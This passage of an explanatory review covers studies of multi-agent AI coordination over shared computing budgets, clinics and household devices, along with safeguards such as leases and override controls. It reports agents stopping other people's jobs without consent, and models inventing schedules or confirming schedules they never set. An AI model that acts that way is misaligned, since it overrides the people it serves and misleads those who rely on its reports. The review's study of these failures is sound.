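*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether a group does better with a single coordinator or with a separate language-model agent for each person. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings. In every scenario, several people had requests that a shared resource could not fully satisfy. The study used up to five models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max) and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

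In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing. In one scenario, 92 jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that language models process), but the budget was 100 million. The researchers described deadlines and consequences in their messages but gave no numerical values, so the agents had to work out which jobs mattered most. In another setting, four programmers each wanted a correction included in a software release before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant rebooking routine patients.

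| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: value included in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and routine patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

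The teams in the table could exchange messages. When they couldn't, their shared-budget scores fell to 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5. The coordinators also fell well short of the possible value, with Sonnet 5's losing about two-thirds of it.

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in shared-budget teams of 4 acted at some point, but only 10% did in teams of 16. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause. Low scores were also associated with late starts and, most of all, with spending on jobs that never finished. The Massachusetts dishwasher similarly reserved electricity for washes that it had no hot water to complete.

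GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. A rule based only on the total score would therefore encourage takeovers, although the person whose job was stopped might object. A language model judged whether there was consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human judgments.

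In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group food order or travel booking, and one person made a special request, such as for only a side dish. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the team. The team's ordering agent was sent the request in 94 to 99% of runs but received it before ordering in only 47 to 67%. The order respected the request in 56 to 68% of cases when the message arrived in time, and in 19 to 36% when it did not.

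### Remedies that lifted teams above the coordinator

Several simple changes helped the teams a great deal. For the shared budget, the researchers added a team lead, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead improved the team's score. Leads told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not sixteen.

In the software release, the researchers told every agent the release manager's order of priority and had a lead drop the lowest-priority item. Both models then reached 97%, higher than their coordinators' scores. Once they had that order, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead.

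In the clinic, the most effective instructions told agents not to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, Opus 5's score rose to 95.3% and Sonnet 5's to 91.8%. Missing information had not been the main problem for Opus 5, since in 80% of its failed cases with scattered information, some agent had ended up with all the facts needed to treat the patient as urgent.

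For group orders, the best single remedy was a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. When the researchers reran failed cases with this check, Opus 5 respected the request in 73.1% of them and Sonnet 5 in 62.3%, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% when the cases were rerun unchanged. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference, presumably because a lead could also order before reading its messages.

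These comparisons somewhat favour the teams, because the researchers designed the remedies for the teams' faults and then compared the improved teams with the original coordinators. A coordinator with the same instructions might have improved too. Still, the results suggest that much of the gap came from missing priorities and unread messages, which a group can fix without giving one agent all the control.

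### What carries over to household devices

The agents in *Worse Together* served different people, whereas a heat pump and a car charger usually serve the same people but have different objectives. If one resident depends on both devices, a takeover by the heat pump wrongs nobody and may be what that resident would choose. But the household problem is harder in another way, because each agent in the study had a description of why its user's request mattered, while a charger whose only objective is a full battery has no information about why tomorrow's journey matters.

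The communication failures can occur no matter whom the agents serve. A dishwasher can start before it has processed a message about a phone call, just as an assistant can order dinner too soon. A household could use similar remedies, with one order of priority for all devices and a check for unread requests before any device starts a long task. The study applies almost directly if two residents each have their own assistant.

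A team of AI agents can also get more done than a single agent but be less aligned, meaning that it follows people's intentions less closely. Paliskara and colleagues cite a study of this in simulated consulting and software firms, *AI organizations are more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

Many agents in *Worse Together* did nothing, so in a home where the dishwasher, washing machine and water heater can all detect a leak, it would also be sensible to make one of them responsible for reporting it.

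### Language models against an ordinary optimiser

A coordinator can be a mathematical optimiser instead of a language model. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) compared five models with an optimiser that finds the cheapest schedule for a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger in under a second. Over one week of British electricity prices, starting everything immediately cost £72.13 and using a midnight timer cost £51.27. The optimiser's schedule cost £24.10, and those of the three language models in this test cost £24.63 to £25.00.

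The models differed much more when saving money conflicted with a limit. The charger used 7.4 kW, the washing machine 2 kW and the dishwasher 1.8 kW. Under a 9 kW limit, the charger could not run at the same time as either of the others.

| Model | Cheapest schedule, ordinary days | Kept to the 9 kW limit | Met all kinds of limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 86% |
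| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 72% | 100% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 36% | 50% | 50% |

GPT-4o-mini found the cheapest schedule on every ordinary day but broke the power limit every time, even when the prompt put limits ahead of cost. A household that chose its coordinator by savings could easily have picked this model.

The 2025 system with an agent for each appliance had no such limit. In the cheapest schedule that *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* gives for one day, the charger starts at 00:15, the washing machine at 02:30 and the dishwasher at 02:45. All three would then run together and draw 11.2 kW. This schedule counted as perfect in that paper but would have failed the 2026 test.

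The coordination failures in that system may have come partly from the format of the commands, which the models wrote as text for a program to interpret. Llama-3.3 scheduled all three appliances in five of five runs, Qwen-3 in one (20%) and GPT-OSS in none. When Jonah and colleagues used a single agent and had the models send structured commands, Qwen-3 scheduled all three appliances in all 36 runs, compared with 75% of runs with text commands. Structured commands therefore helped, but Qwen-3's 20% and 75% results both came from text commands, so the difference between them must have other causes, such as the prompts, the number of agents or chance.

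Some failures would have been hard for a resident to notice. Claude and Gemini correctly explained that a task had to finish by 06:30, then scheduled it half an hour too late. When no valid schedule existed, Qwen-3 made one up in seven runs and Llama-3.3 in six. With text commands, Claude sometimes confirmed a schedule without having set one. Jonah and colleagues therefore recommend that ordinary software check every schedule before any device acts on it. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the check takes so little computing that it is worth keeping.

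One test was mainly about whether the assistant should follow the resident's instruction or a conflicting deadline from the resident's calendar. The researchers counted following the calendar as correct, so GPT-4o-mini failed by doing what the resident had asked. This scoring is reasonable if the resident forgot about an early meeting, but if the resident cancelled the meeting without updating the calendar, the assistant should follow the instruction. The assistant could find out by asking the resident.

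### HearthNet: permission that expires

A correct decision can also be out of date by the time a device carries it out. Suppose a coordinator approves dimming the lights, the program controlling them crashes, and a resident turns them up to read. When the program restarts, it may send the old command. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prevents this with leases, which are short-term permissions to carry out a particular action.

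HearthNet has a language-model coordinator, two manager agents that each control a group of devices, and a fourth agent that only keeps records. A manager proposes an action and the coordinator approves it by issuing a lease. The lease lists the manager, the device, the permitted action and its limits, the expiry time and the reason. It also lists the versions of the home's records and policy used in the decision. A small program called an adapter passes commands to the device and rejects any command whose lease is missing, expired, based on an outdated record or too narrow to cover the command. In the example, the resident's change would have updated the record, so the old command would fail.

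Zhan and colleagues tested HearthNet with real lights, speakers, a camera and a television. In the first demonstration, a user wrote "I'm working from home today", which the coordinator interpreted as a request for lights below 60% brightness, quiet background sound and no television. It succeeded in four of five runs, typically in about eight seconds, and failed once because a model misidentified an app's icon. In the second, a scheduled evening routine tried to dim the lights to 20%. The coordinator kept the earlier setting in all five runs because it ranked a user's request above a schedule. In the third, HearthNet rejected all five outdated commands and all five invalid leases without rejecting any valid ones.

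Zhan and colleagues describe the lighting in the second demonstration as explicitly requested by the user, but the user had mentioned only working from home. The coordinator inferred the brightness and then protected that setting as if the user had commanded it. A real resident might have preferred the evening routine. Records should therefore separate what a resident said from what a model inferred, and inferences should have less authority.

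Leases also can't correct a bad decision. If the coordinator approves the wrong brightness, the lease is still valid and the lights change. Since only the coordinator can issue leases, managers can't change anything while it is down. The tests covered one home with four agents and about ten devices, and assumed that agents might crash but would not deceive. Five runs are enough for a check that only compares version numbers, but they are weaker evidence of a language model's judgment, because a model that got one conflict in three wrong would still have about a 13% chance of getting all five right.

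### One agent with several principals

A coordinator in a shared home usually has more than one principal, meaning a person for whom it acts. *Multi-user large language model agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies such agents. Sending every request to one agent prevents unread messages, but the agent must still decide whose request counts for more.

In shared-budget tests with four users, Paliskara and colleagues found that Opus 5 spread the results across users more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. A household that changes its assistant's model might therefore unintentionally change how evenly the assistant treats its members.

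An assistant that learns from instructions could also favor the residents who use it most. If one resident gives it twenty instructions a week and another gives it two, it will have far more evidence of what the first resident likes and could easily treat that person's preferences as the household's. Setting each resident's influence separately from the number of instructions they give would avoid this.

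Explanations are also difficult when an assistant serves several residents. Suppose one resident asks for extra heating because of an illness they want to keep private. If another resident asks why the heating is on, a full answer would reveal the illness, and a false one would make the assistant untrustworthy. The assistant could say that a resident asked for it and that the reason is private, but in a two-person home that identifies who asked.

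### Keeping decisions answerable to residents

Residents need to be able to find out why a device acted and change the result. An order of authority helps with both if it is short enough to remember. It might put safety first, then binding limits on power, then a resident's current command, then rules the household has agreed, and finally requests from devices and companies. In the opening example, this order keeps the room at 21 °C.

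A command's authority should also expire. Matter lets a thermostat hold a temperature until a set time, so the resident's 21 °C could last until 22:00, when the saving program could take over. The order cannot settle a dispute between two residents with equal authority. They could divide authority by room, or agree not to change a shared setting by more than a degree without asking each other.

A log should record who or what made each request, which rule decided between them and what the device then did. The record of what the device did should come from the device itself, because a language model's account of its schedule can be wrong. HearthNet saved all 153 events in its tests to a permanent history, which is useful for tracing faults. But in a family home, the same history would show when each person came home or got up at night, and one resident could use it to watch another. Deleting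 most entries after a few days would reduce that risk while leaving enough time to investigate problems such as a cold shower.

Undo works well for a lamp but not for a door that was unlocked for an hour or electricity the heating has already used, so an arbiter should ask before it takes a step it can't reverse. Undoing a decision should also remove anything the software learned from it. Otherwise, a resident who turns the heating back down may have to do it again the next evening.

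Residents need an override control that works even when the internet or the coordinator fails, such as a button on the device itself. The home also needs a plan for the other devices. If a resident of the 9 kW home presses the charger's button because of an unexpected trip, the home must stop the heat pump and the water heater to avoid tripping the breaker. Charging for an urgent trip may be worth far more than the usual €0.60, and only the resident can judge that. The charger's screen should show that the heating and hot water will stop for an hour, then let the resident go ahead.
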